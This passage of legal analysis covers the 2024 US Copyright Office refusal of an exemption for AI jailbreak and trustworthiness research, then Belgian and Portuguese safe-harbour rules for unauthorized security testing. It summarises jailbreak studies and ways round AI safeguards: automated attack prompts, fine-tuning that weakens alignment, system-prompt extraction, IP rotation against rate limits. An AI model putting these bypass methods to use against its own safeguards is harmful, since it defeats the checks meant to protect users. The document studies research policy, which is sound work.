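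The proposal restricts publication more loosely, requiring the tester to use the findings primarily to promote trustworthiness. Someone who posts a working jailbreak to show off would fail this test, but someone who posts it to push a slow company into fixing it might pass, even though readers could do the same damage with either post. Like the security exemption, the proposal sets no deadline and does not require the tester to notify the developer.

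In its first comment, the council said that the security exemption might not cover manipulating a generative AI system "to produce synthetic child abuse material." It listed this example alongside racial and gender discrimination. The clause on other laws would have left a tester who produced such an image open to prosecution. Under the proposed definition, though, a tester may investigate either such an image or a biased answer about housing, and the same rules apply to handling both.

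The researchers whose studies the proponents cited were more careful than the proposed exemption required. The U.S. Copyright Office found that they had added disclaimers, withheld outputs, disclosed only a few examples, or redacted and abbreviated the harmful parts. In "*Do Anything Now*," a study of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, Xinyue Shen and colleagues opened with a disclaimer and shortened the model's output. Daniel Kang and colleagues, who studied how attackers could misuse language models, printed seven examples. Andy Zou and colleagues put a few abbreviated examples in the body of their paper on automated attacks and, after a warning, four complete outputs in an appendix.

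These measures differ a lot in strength. A warning tells readers what is coming but keeps nothing from them, whereas withholding an output prevents anyone from using it. All the measures apply to what the model produced, and none withholds the method, which a reader could use to obtain outputs the researchers never saw.

The researchers also did not clearly adjust their methods to the danger. Shen and colleagues tested thirteen scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy forbade, including malware and physical harm as well as legal opinions and political lobbying. The Register saw no meaningful difference in technique or reporting between research goals, and took this as a reason to treat trustworthiness research as a single category. The similarity also suggests that these papers offered little guidance on when a finding is too dangerous to report in the usual way.

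The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) is the transcript of two hours of discussion on April 17, 2024, in which no one asked what a tester should do with a dangerous output. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that testers deliberately bypass safeguards to find the rare cases in which a system displays inappropriate content, so that its owner can fix them. Participants discussed publishing mainly in the exchange about the word "solely." Geiger mentioned that company bounty programs have their own disclosure terms, as one of several limitations of those programs.

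The closest anyone came to discussing misuse of the results was when Morgan Reed, president of the trade group ACT | The App Association, asked whether a company could test a rival's model and then train its own model on what it learned. Geiger thought that would probably fall outside the exemption, because building a commercial product isn't solely research. The opponents otherwise worried that testers might expose films, games and music by breaking copy protection.

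### The supporting letters

The Justice Department's computer crime section, CCIPS, wrote in support on April 15. In the passages that the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers quoted, CCIPS said the law should exempt research on potentially harmful AI outputs, just as it should exempt security research that neither causes nor is intended to cause copyright infringement. It thought the existing exemption already covered many kinds of research on the security and integrity of AI models but might not be broad enough for the rest. It asked the office to clarify how that exemption applies to AI security research and to consider how to cover good-faith research into "bias and other harmful and unlawful outputs."

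The word "unlawful" in the prosecutors' letter shows that they were willing to support research into outputs that break the law, at least as a matter of copyright. Their main condition was good faith, and the quoted passages contain no special rule for storing or sharing such outputs.

In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that he preferred to expand the existing exemption to cover safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs, as well as security flaws. He wanted to keep the conditions that research be done in a safe environment, aim primarily to improve the security or safety of computer programs, and not facilitate copyright infringement. *Senate Intel Chairman Urges U.S. Copyright Office to Expand Good-Faith Security Research* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2024) includes the full letter.

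Warner also added a condition for research on watermarks and content credentials, which help people tell where an image came from. He accepted that independent research could make these measures stronger. But he worried about fraud and intimate images made without consent, so he asked the office not to protect efforts to undermine the measures unless there were "very clear indicia of good faith."

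This is the only place in the known terms of the two letters where a supporter asked for stronger evidence of good faith because of what the research could enable. A reliable way to remove watermarks is useful to a forger even if the person who found it meant well. The same reasoning would apply to a universal jailbreak, though Warner didn't extend it that far. He also didn't explain what evidence would be clear enough.

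The council and the academics replied that they agreed with Warner and had included safeguards in their text for that reason. But these were the general safeguards from the security exemption, such as the limits on purpose and environment. None of them mentions watermarks or requires more evidence from someone who attacks a watermark.

### The opponents' case

The opponents mostly represented copyright owners and software companies. Joint Creators II spoke for the film, recording, video game and news industries. DVD CCA and AACS LA license the technology that protects DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Reed of ACT, which represents app developers, said he agreed with the proponents that bias testing is important, but he doubted that a copyright proceeding was the right place to deal with it.

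They first complained that the proposal had no clear boundary. DVD CCA and AACS LA called the stated purposes "effectively without any limit at all." Steven Englund, who represented Joint Creators II, pointed out that streaming services, video games and credit card fraud systems all use AI, so someone could claim to be testing almost any of them. Michael Ayers of AACS LA brought up a Blu-ray player that uses AI to sharpen old films. He asked whether a researcher could break into it to test it for racial bias.

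Geiger said yes and called it a terrific example. He argued that the proposal was still narrower than the security exemption, which covers computer programs whether or not they involve AI. His answer was fair about the range of programs, but less so about the range of purposes. People agree on the central cases of a "security flaw", but they can disagree about whether an output is harmful at all. Reed made a similar point about bias bounties, saying that a security tester either gains control of a machine or doesn't, whereas a judgment about bias depends on culture and context.

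The opponents also said it was too early to act because the Copyright Office was still studying AI and NIST was working on red teaming. Longpre replied that hundreds of millions of people, including children, already used these systems, and that researchers couldn't wait another three years.

Reed said early in the hearing that, from a company's point of view, someone who tests its system without contacting it first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that the company has good reason to block them. Longpre later said his MIT lab had emailed a developer about a planned study and never got a reply. Reed was disappointed, but thought researchers and companies could solve much of the problem through better communication. Geiger disagreed, arguing that researchers couldn't negotiate with every operator and that having to do so would threaten their independence. He also stressed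 that companies could still block anyone they liked. The exemption would only protect a researcher from liability under Section 1201 afterwards.

The more damaging objection was that the researchers' real obstacle was contractual. They feared that companies would close their accounts or sue them for breaking the terms of service, and a copyright exemption can't prevent either. Englund said he had searched the open letter for any mention of Section 1201 or circumvention and found none. Longpre replied that it was a short community letter about legal reprisals in general, so it didn't name particular statutes.

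Geiger tried to distinguish a company's contract terms from its technical barriers. A company may suspend an account because of its terms, but the suspension itself is a barrier, as are limits on the number of requests and filters that block dangerous answers. In his view, a researcher who gets around one of these may be circumventing a technical measure under Section 1201, whatever the contract says.

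Earlier in the hearing, Kevin Li, an AI adviser at the NTIA, asked whether a jailbreak prompt that reveals information about the underlying system would violate Section 1201 without an exemption. Taylor said no, and compared such prompts to video game cheats, which change how the program behaves without bypassing an access control. Ayers doubted that such a prompt would count as circumvention, and Englund thought the record contained too little information to say. Geiger said it would be a violation if the information was a copyrighted work and the safeguard prevented access to it.

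Some opponents of the exemption thought Section 1201 probably didn't cover jailbreaking anyway, while its supporters had to argue that researchers might be breaking the law. Geiger saw that his side could gain something even if it lost this argument. He said that if jailbreak prompts weren't circumvention, it would be excellent for the opponents and the Copyright Office to clarify that in writing.

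## Why the Copyright Office refused the AI exemption

On October 18, 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended that the Librarian of Congress refuse the exemption for AI trustworthiness research. She called the research socially important, but the rulemaking only lets her consider whether Section 1201 prevents lawful uses of copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office stressed that a refusal is not a judgment on the benefits of the activity. Its *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) reported that the Librarian adopted all her recommendations.

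The supporters had to show that their proposal covered copyrighted works, that the research didn't infringe those copyrights, and that Section 1201 was stopping the research or would probably do so within three years. The Register mostly accepted the first two points. On the third, she concluded that the researchers probably weren't violating Section 1201 and that an exemption wouldn't solve their actual problems.

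### The narrowed class

The Register rewrote the proposal to match the evidence before judging it. Her version covered programs that are components of generative AI systems, but only for good-faith trustworthiness research on systems offered as online services.

The supporters had asked for access to programs on any device "on which an AI system operates." On a phone with an AI assistant, that could include every unrelated app. The Register limited the class to programs that belong to the AI system itself. She also left out AI that doesn't generate content, because nobody had given an example of Section 1201 hindering research on such a system.

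The Office set aside devices that researchers own and models that they run themselves for a similar reason. The studies in evidence mostly covered services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. Some researchers had also tested models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 2, but the exemption's supporters didn't identify any who had problems doing so. Longpre and colleagues had written that outside testers concentrate on Meta's open models because nobody can close their accounts for testing them.

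The Register then dealt with the clause that required the operator's authorization. Circumvention, by definition, happens without the copyright owner's authority, so a tester with the company's permission wouldn't need an exemption. She therefore considered only unauthorized tests of online services.

As a result, the decision is most useful to people who type prompts into someone else's chatbot. It barely addresses a tester who breaks the encryption on a household robot to examine the model inside. That tester is probably circumventing an access control and would have to rely on the security exemption.

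### The finding on fair use

The Register thought copyright probably protects at least some of the programs around a chatbot, which include the user interface, the filters and the code that enforces usage limits. She left two questions about the model itself open. It was unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in a trained model, and customers of an online service may never reach the model directly, because other programs pass the messages back and forth.

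She then asked whether the research would be fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Fair use depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copies, and the effect on the market for the work. The supporters argued that researchers study the software to assess it, that code is more functional than creative, that researchers need to copy very little of it, and that a paper about a chatbot's failures doesn't compete with the chatbot. The Register concluded that all four factors would favor the researchers if a copyright owner had a viable claim against them, which she doubted. The opponents had warned about exposing films and games, but many of their concerns no longer applied once she limited the class to online AI services.

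NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the Register, came to the same view. Its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) adds that copyright law doesn't count damage to a developer's reputation as harm to the market. A jailbreak study therefore doesn't infringe copyright just because it embarrasses the developer.

The fair use finding concerns only the copying of the developer's software. The four factors don't measure the danger of what a tester learns, and a tester who copies none of the software may still come away with instructions for making a nerve agent.

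### The two statutory tests

Someone violates the ban on circumvention only if they circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access to a work." To circumvent a measure is, without the copyright owner's authority, to unscramble or decrypt a work or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to get access.

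A password system is the standard example, because it lets users in after they enter information the owner has authorized. "Effectively" is slightly misleading, because the definition describes how a measure works and doesn't set a minimum strength. Even a guessable password can qualify, and a very reliable filter may fall outside the definition if it doesn't work this way.

### Accounts and rate limits

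The Register agreed that login systems are a "paradigmatic" access control and that researchers who hacked into one could violate Section 1201. But the supporters had described researchers who logged in with valid credentials after opening new accounts following a ban, borrowing a colleague's account, or signing up while intending to break the terms of service.

Most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even if the user had no permission to use them. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York court found that a defendant who entered a password generated by the plaintiff hadn't bypassed the password check as a control on access. A California court added in *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023) that circumvention requires some manipulation of the technology, and that a password passing from one person to another isn't enough.

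The Register followed these courts but added in a footnote, "This is not an approval of this conduct." NTIA agreed about accounts, reasoning that if opening a new account after a suspension were circumvention, a huge number of ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become Section 1201 cases, possibly even criminal ones. The agency compared this with the CFAA, which courts have declined to read that broadly. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), for example, a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that researchers would not commit a crime under that act by giving job websites false information to test them for race and gender discrimination.

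A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. The Register argued that it doesn't fit the definition of an access control because it doesn't require users to supply something, as a password does, but only to stop making requests for a while. NTIA made the related point that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has had access to the program.

The supporters mentioned two main ways around these limits. Some researchers program their software to wait longer after each error message. The Register thought this was closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. Others switch between internet addresses. She was more cautious about this method because she had little evidence. She relied on *Couponcabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers.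 An Indiana court rejected the Section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

The conclusion about internet addresses is the weaker of the two. Someone who keeps changing address to get past a limit escapes Section 1201 only because the limit doesn't count as an access control, and a court with fuller technical evidence might decide that a particular limit does.

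### Model safeguards

The part of the decision that matters most to jailbreak testers covers safeguards. The U.S. Copyright Office divided them into external filters that check prompts and answers, hidden text that an operator adds to a user's prompt to guide the model, and alignment training, which makes the model itself less likely to produce harmful text.

The Register concluded that none of these effectively controls access to a work. A user doesn't need to supply any special information to use the system, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass the filters and get an answer. She also noted that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts was blurry. Kang and colleagues had found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. Nvidia's filtering tool blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests in a small test, but also 2% to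 5% of helpful ones. People also disagree about what a model should refuse.

Safeguards have improved since those studies, so the failure rates would be a poor basis for the same decision today. The main argument, which helps testers, doesn't depend on those rates, because even a filter that caught every dangerous request would let ordinary users into the system without a key.

The Register added that even if the safeguards were access controls, jailbreak prompts probably wouldn't circumvent them. She saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. The filter keeps running as designed even when the tester gets around what the developer intended, so any punishment comes from how the company interprets its terms. She thought the automated attacks that Zou and colleagues published came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even these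 attacks bypassed alignment training any more than a cleverly worded prompt did.

This second argument is less convincing. Many conventional attacks also consist of text that a program processes in the normal way. For example, an intruder may type text into a website's search box that makes the database return private records, and few people would say that the intruder had left the site's protections alone. A better distinction is that a typical jailbreak involves no copyrighted work that already exists behind the filter, since the model composes the forbidden answer when someone asks for it.

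The academics had also briefly mentioned fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment training, sometimes by accident. The Register reasoned that a measure customers can damage unintentionally, through ordinary use of a service, is unlikely to be an effective access control.

### The missing evidence of harm

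The supporters also had to show that, without Section 1201, researchers would have lawful access to what they needed. The Register thought the obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. A company can close accounts, refuse to sell more usage, stop showing researchers the numerical scores behind a model's answers, or change a model in the middle of a study without telling anyone. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't stop a company from doing any of this. Longpre and colleagues had themselves written that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions.

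The supporters' examples didn't help them much either. The Hacking Policy Council had cited *Masterkey* (2024), a jailbreak study by Gelei Deng and colleagues. The researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because its owner, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. But they didn't say they had considered getting around the suspensions and held back for legal reasons. They also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any incident. The artist whom Midjourney kept banning opened two more accounts and finished the project. The Register found no sign that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim over those accounts.

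The remaining claim was that fear of Section 1201 was discouraging research in general. Longpre and colleagues had supported it with three facts: security researchers had once needed an exemption, OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking, and someone had now petitioned for an AI exemption. The Register answered that the security researchers had done different work and presented different evidence, that OpenAI's accusation had no clear link to Section 1201, and that a petition can't serve as evidence for the exemption it requests.

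NTIA was more willing to believe the researchers. It argued that terms of service don't cancel out the effect of Section 1201, because a researcher may face much lighter consequences for breaking a contract than for violating a federal statute. The Register had accepted similar reasoning in 2021, when she dropped the condition about other laws from the security exemption. This time she wanted at least one concrete example of a study that someone had abandoned or avoided because of Section 1201.

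A researcher who gives up on a project usually doesn't publish a paper about it, so this kind of harm is hard to document. Still, the supporters had an open letter with more than 350 signatures, and they should have been able to find one person with a specific story. In the same rulemaking, the Register granted an exemption for repairing commercial kitchen equipment such as soft-serve machines, because its supporters had shown how the ban was hurting the people who use them. She refused to extend it to all industrial equipment, where the evidence was weaker.

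She also saw a risk that, if the office exempted good-faith jailbreak research without proof that Section 1201 restricted it, people would infer that jailbreaking without an exemption was illegal. A student who tries to jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity and doesn't meet the exemption's conditions could have ended up worse off.

### The dispute over hidden system prompts

NTIA wanted the office to grant the exemption if any of the research involved circumvention, and it thought some did. Its example was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model about how to behave. These instructions might be protected by copyright. If the operator has installed a safeguard to stop the model from revealing them, and a researcher uses a jailbreak prompt to extract them, the researcher has, in NTIA's view, circumvented an access control.

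The Register replied in a couple of sentences that jailbreak prompting, as the supporters had described it, was unlikely to involve measures that Section 1201 covers. She didn't separately analyze the case of a hidden text.

That reply overlooks how a system prompt differs from a recipe that the model makes up on request. The system prompt exists before the tester arrives, and the safeguard does keep users from reading it. Countless other prompts get through, but that doesn't help the reply, because those prompts don't reveal the text. The Register could have found a better answer in the statute, under which an access control has to require some information or process that the owner has authorized for gaining access. If the operator wants the model to keep its instructions secret from every user, there may be no authorized way to gain access. The safeguard might then not count as an access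 control, though a court could decide either way.

The disagreement has limited bearing on tests for dangerous outputs. When a model writes instructions for making a poison, the user normally isn't getting access to the developer's copyrighted work, so even under NTIA's reasoning the jailbreak wouldn't obviously be a violation. The legal risk is greater for a tester who also extracts the system prompt to find out what the operator has told the model to refuse. It may also be greater for someone who checks whether a model will recite a copyrighted novel, because the safeguard then blocks access to an existing work.

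### The request to read the security exemption broadly

NTIA asked the Register, if she refused a new exemption, to interpret the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research. It suggested that a biased or harmful output could itself count as a "security flaw or vulnerability," since correcting it would make the system safer. It worried that a narrow reading would also deter people whose work was close to the edge of the exemption.

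The Register declined for three reasons. The process requires a petition to expand the security exemption, and nobody had filed one. She wasn't sure the supporters could have met the burden of proof, because the two exemptions covered "distinct uses." The security exemption also requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization, so a broader reading wouldn't have helped people who test chatbots against a company's wishes.

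The Register of Copyrights left open the possibility that a harmful output can be a security flaw. A tester can still cite her broad reading of that phrase in 2021, when she accepted that it covered privacy flaws, but an opponent can now cite the words "distinct uses." Someone who defeats a safeguard to see whether a model will help with a weapon has a better claim to be doing security research than someone who measures political bias, though neither can be confident that the claim would succeed.

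### Testing on other people's servers

NTIA's draft of the exemption kept most of the council's wording but removed the requirement of lawful acquisition or authorization, which NTIA thought made little sense for research that companies hadn't authorized. The Register didn't need to decide this issue, but she noted that earlier exemptions were meant for works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or could otherwise lawfully access. She said that letting researchers circumvent controls on servers they had no legal right to use would be a "dramatic expansion," and that she would have "significant reservations" about it.

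She said she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to the company, which pays for the computing. Running a large model many times is expensive, and if testers used a great deal of computing, the company might be less able to offer free or cheap access to everyone else.

These are sensible worries, and a future petitioner could answer some of them by offering to cap the number of requests or pay for them. The risk of abuse is harder to answer. The Register didn't explain what abuse she had in mind, and a limit on computing costs wouldn't stop a tester from getting a single answer dangerous enough to matter. Still, her mention of abuse is the closest the decision comes to weighing the harm that testing an AI system might do to other people.

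### The value of the refusal to testers

A developer that wants to sue a tester over a jailbreak prompt now has to explain why the U.S. Copyright Office was wrong. This gives testers some protection, but not immunity. Judges may find the office's view persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and the Register qualified her findings with phrases such as "on this record." A developer could produce a better record, with engineers explaining exactly which program is behind which filter. If the judge then decided that the prompt was circumvention, the tester would have no AI exemption to rely on.

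In one respect, though, the refusal is better for testers than the exemption would have been. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) confirms that an exemption would have left the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools in place. A researcher might therefore not have been free to publish the program behind an automated attack. If jailbreak prompts don't circumvent anything, a program that writes them probably isn't a circumvention tool, and Section 1201 doesn't stop anyone from releasing it.

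The drawback of the Register's reading is that good faith becomes irrelevant. A court would never reach the questions it could have asked under the proposed exemption, such as whether the tester worked in a safe environment and used the findings to make the system more trustworthy. Section 1201 treats someone who privately reports a universal jailbreak to the developer the same as someone who posts it online for anyone to use, because neither has circumvented an access control.

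The office didn't set a standard to fill this gap. It mentioned that researchers had redacted or withheld harmful outputs, but only when describing their methods, and it didn't say that others should do the same. The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act and that other agencies might have the authority to do so. Companies can still ban testers whose prompts are legal under Section 1201.

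### Models behind identity checks

The Register was considering chatbots that anyone could use after signing up. Her reasoning is harder to apply if a developer limits its model's most dangerous capabilities to people who have proved who they are. For example, a company might offer biologists a less restricted version of its model after checking their identity and employer. That check looks much more like a password than a content filter does, because the user has to supply information to get in.

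| What the tester does | Is it circumvention? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses an approved colleague's login | Probably not | The credentials are valid |
| Gives false information and receives a real login | Probably not | Courts have distinguished deception from defeating the technology |
| Hacks the login system | Probably | The tester bypasses the check itself |
| Gets the restricted answer from an ordinary account by prompting | Uncertain, but probably not | The tester may never enter the restricted version |

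The case law on deception is fairly strong. In *Dish Network v. World Cable* (2012), a New York court said that using deception to access copyrighted material isn't the kind of circumvention Congress had in mind. Hacking is different, and NTIA gave examples that might count as circumvention, such as guessing login details by brute force or breaking into a company's servers to change an account's status.

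Whether prompting raises a copyright problem depends on how the company built its system. If the restricted version is a separate program, a tester who prompts the public version into giving the same answer hasn't gained access to that program. Getting the answer may expose a serious safety failure, but it isn't obviously a copyright violation.

Suppose that everyone uses the same model, and a filter lets dangerous answers through only to verified users. The company could argue that verification is the "information" the statute requires, and that the jailbreak bypasses it. That would answer the Register's point that safeguards don't require anything from the user. But the company would still have to identify the copyrighted work that the check protects. An ordinary user already has access to the interface, and the forbidden answer is probably not a work the company owns. So the Register's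 conclusion may well survive, but without the support of her point about what safeguards require.

The table gives testers only limited reassurance, because an act that may be safe under Section 1201, such as borrowing a colleague's login, can still lead to charges under the CFAA. The Justice Department's policy allows charges against people who knowingly enter a part of a computer that is closed to them, and an identity check makes it much harder for a tester to claim they didn't know it was closed.

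### Later lawsuits over access controls

The Register relied on district court decisions for accounts and rate limits. Those decisions don't bind other judges, and none was about jailbreaking an AI model. In some newer disputes over AI and Section 1201, the AI company is accused of circumvention.

In February 2026, three YouTubers and podcasters filed a class action accusing Meta of bypassing technical protections to scrape their videos and train its V-JEPA models. The complaint's only claim is under Section 1201(a), according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from February 2026* (2026).

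A case like this could affect testers even though it doesn't involve jailbreaks. If a court decided that barriers to mass downloading control access to videos, a developer could cite the decision against a researcher who had evaded a rate limit. A decision that such barriers are not access controls would strengthen the Register's reading. AI companies defending themselves against scraping claims benefit from a narrow definition of access controls, but the same definition protects people who jailbreak their models.

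### The 2027 rulemaking

Supporters of an AI exemption could try again in the next cycle, which the Copyright Office opened on June 9, 2026, with petitions due on August 24. On October 28 the office published a notice sorting the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* summarizes the notice but gives the subject of only one class, Class 8, which is about repair. It is unclear from the summary whether any of the ten covers AI research.

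The Copyright Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research among the existing exemptions. Renewal keeps the wording unchanged, so the phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" and the requirement of lawful acquisition or authorization would stay in force until October 2030. Anyone who wanted a clause on AI or on dangerous findings had to petition for it separately.

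First-round comments are due on December 7, 2026, opposition comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Virtual hearings will follow, and the new exemptions are due to take effect in October 2027.

The U.S. Copyright Office wants supporters of an exemption to present their complete legal argument and all their evidence in the first round, and it won't accept new issues or evidence in the replies or later. In 2024 the academics joined only at the reply stage, and the supporters gave their fullest explanation of which technical barriers they meant in the replies. Supporters who wait that long in this cycle risk having the office disregard their evidence.

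To make a stronger case than in 2024, petitioners would cite a researcher who dropped a specific study because of Section 1201, or a developer's letter threatening a claim under it. They would also identify a particular barrier and the copyrighted program behind it. Identity checks might be such a barrier, but relying on them would again raise the Register's reservations about letting people into servers they have no right to use.

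If none of the ten classes covers AI research, it is probably too late to add one, because the office accepts late petitions only for good cause. The next chance for an exemption would then be the cycle ending in October 2030, unless Congress acts first.

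## Belgian and Portuguese rules for unauthorized security testing

Belgium and Portugal define good faith by a list of conditions. A tester who meets all of them can break into a stranger's computer system without permission and avoid punishment for hacking, but can lose that protection altogether by missing one, such as Belgium's 24-hour deadline for a first report. In the United States, the rules set no fixed deadline for reporting a flaw, and testers mostly have to argue afterwards that they acted in good faith.

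### The Belgian conditions

Until 2023, hacking without permission was a crime in Belgium even if the hacker only wanted to help, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Since February 15 of that year, Belgian law has protected well-meaning hackers even if the organization they tested never agreed to it, as Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) reports. The protection is now in the law of April 26, 2024, which implements NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity. The conditions are in Article 23 of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi établissant un cadre pour la cybersécurité des réseaux* (2024), a text that the Belgian Chamber of Representatives adopted unchanged from its committee. The researcher must:

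- act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm
- send a short notice, identifying the system and describing the potential flaw, to the responsible organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of discovery
- send both of them a full notice within 72 hours of discovery
- do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it
- not publicly disclose information about the flaw or the vulnerable systems without the center's agreement
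- sign a written agreement on methods before testing certain state bodies and sensitive sites, including the police, the intelligence services, the courts and major nuclear facilities

The national center, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, explains how it reads these conditions in a procedure last updated in August 2025. On intent, it says researchers may not try to make money from a finding, whether from the organization or from anyone else, unless the parties agreed on a reward beforehand, for example through a bug-bounty program. It also suggests that researchers identify themselves while testing, for example with a recognizable header. An attacker has little reason to do that, so it gives a court better evidence of intent than the researcher's word.

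Parewyck (2025), in *Protecting Ethical Hackers Under Belgian Law*, reaches the same conclusion about payment for a different reason. A researcher who demands money when the company has no reward program has probably gone beyond what was necessary to verify and report the flaw, and therefore fails the proportionality condition. Withholding details until the company pays would also break the 72-hour rule.

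The proportionality condition limits what a tester may do during the test. In the center's view, gaining unauthorized access, copying data, changing data and intercepting communications can all be proportionate, depending on the context. Installing malware, flooding a service with traffic, phishing, stealing passwords and deleting data probably are not. A tester who can demonstrate the flaw on a small scale may not go on to find out how far they can get.

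The deadlines start when the researcher should reasonably have known that they had found a potential vulnerability, which leaves some time to check it first. The full notice must include precise steps for reproducing the flaw. The center recommends logging everything done to the system, partly to prove that the reports were on time.

Article 23 excuses only hacking, tampering with data, intercepting communications and breaching professional secrecy. It doesn't bind other countries, so a tester in Brussels who attacks a server in Virginia could still face charges in the United States. The center reviews whether researchers have met the conditions, with prosecutors where appropriate, but judicial authorities make the final decision. A court could therefore rule against a tester who followed the center's advice.

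### The Portuguese conditions

Portugal published Decree-Law 125/2025 on December 4, 2025 to implement the same directive, and it took effect on April 3, 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. The decree added Article 8-A to the country's cybercrime law. The article covers acts that are not punishable because of the public interest in cybersecurity, including unauthorized access and data interception.

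Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* reports that the law protects researchers only if their sole purpose is to find flaws and make systems more secure, and they don't aim to earn anything beyond their normal pay. An employee of a security firm can therefore keep drawing a salary, but it's unclear whether bounties count as normal pay for a freelancer who lives on them.

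The Portuguese law bans denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working, along with phishing, password theft and malware. It also forbids researchers to disrupt a service or steal personal information. The Belgian center discourages much the same techniques, but its list is guidance on what may be disproportionate "depending on the context," so a tester has some room to argue that an unusual case justified an unusual method. The Portuguese ban seems to leave less room for that argument.

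In Portugal, researchers must quickly report a flaw to the system's owner, the data protection regulator and the National Cybersecurity Centre. They must keep any data they collected secret and delete it within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw. Belgium's cybersecurity center asks for deletion within a reasonable time after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

### Ten copied records

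Suppose a tester notices on a Monday morning that changing a number in the web address of a clinic's booking site shows another patient's appointment. They copy ten records as proof, report the flaw and want to write an article about it.

In Belgium, the tester must send both the clinic and the center the short notice by Tuesday morning and the full one by Thursday morning. Whether copying data is proportionate depends partly on the number of records. Two might be enough to show that the site exposes strangers' appointments, so the tester would need a reason for copying the other eight, such as checking whether the flaw affects every department. Downloading the whole database to show the same thing would almost certainly be disproportionate.

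The tester also becomes responsible for the ten records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The center wants researchers to store personal data securely, preferably encrypted and anonymized, and to delete it when the reporting procedure or any legal proceedings end. If someone steals the tester's laptop and this puts the patients at risk, the tester has to inform the clinic and the data protection authority within 72 hours.

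It is less clear whether the tester could lawfully collect the ten records in Portugal. The law forbids stealing personal information, but it also requires testers to delete the data they collect, so it must allow them to collect some. A Portuguese court would probably ask, as a Belgian one would, whether the tester needed all ten. Once the clinic repairs the site, the tester has 10 days to delete the records. An article published six months later would have to rely on the clinic or the authorities for confirmation, because the tester would no longer have the records.

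In Belgium, a tester must ask for official approval before publishing an article. Hackread describes no such requirement in Portugal, although the Portuguese secrecy rule would keep patients' details out of the article.

### The dispute over official consent to publish

The Belgian restriction covers private sharing as well as publication. Without the center's consent, researchers may not give anyone outside the research information from the report that would reveal the organization, the vulnerable system, the specific flaw or how to exploit it. They can still discuss types of flaws in general terms. For example, the tester could write that booking sites sometimes expose appointments, but could not name the clinic or explain what to change in the web address.

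To publish more, the tester sends the center a formal request. The center contacts the organization, discusses timing with both sides, and decides. Its procedure lists five factors:

- how severe the flaw is and how far someone could exploit it
- how critical the affected organizations are
- how easily others could detect the flaw, and how likely they are to exploit it
- whether the affected systems have a fix
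- whether it is possible to validate the flaw

This arrangement can keep flaws hidden. Researchers usually set a publication deadline to pressure slow companies. If the state has to consent to publication, a company that does nothing may even benefit, since the lack of a fix is a reason to refuse. Meanwhile, the clinic's patients would go on using the site without knowing about the risk. A government agency may also be reluctant to publicize weaknesses in other government agencies.

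A reasonable reply is that the center, not the company, makes the decision, and Article 22 requires the center to make sure someone follows up diligently on the flaw. It can also negotiate a timetable for disclosure. Under the 2025 procedure, if the center hasn't decided within 90 days of the formal request, the researcher may assume it doesn't object. The objection was much stronger under an earlier version of the procedure, in Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*, which had neither the 90-day rule nor the list of factors and said only that the center would take the organization's position and context into account.

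The 90-day rule applies when the center doesn't respond, but not when it refuses, and the procedure doesn't limit how long a refusal can last. Relying on silence also carries a small legal risk, because the statute requires the center's agreement and sets no deadline. A tester who publishes on day 91 depends on a judge accepting the center's silence as agreement. Most judges probably would, since it would be harsh to punish someone for trusting the center's own published rule.

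When a company is going to patch an ordinary software flaw, the consent requirement probably means the public learns about the flaw a few months later. The requirement does more harm if no patch is coming, because the public may never learn which system is unsafe.

### German and British reform

Germany and Britain have moved more slowly. After Belgium announced its framework, The Record listed Germany as one of 14 other EU countries at various stages of writing rules on vulnerability reporting. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in November 2024 that would have protected people who enter a system to find a flaw and report it, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

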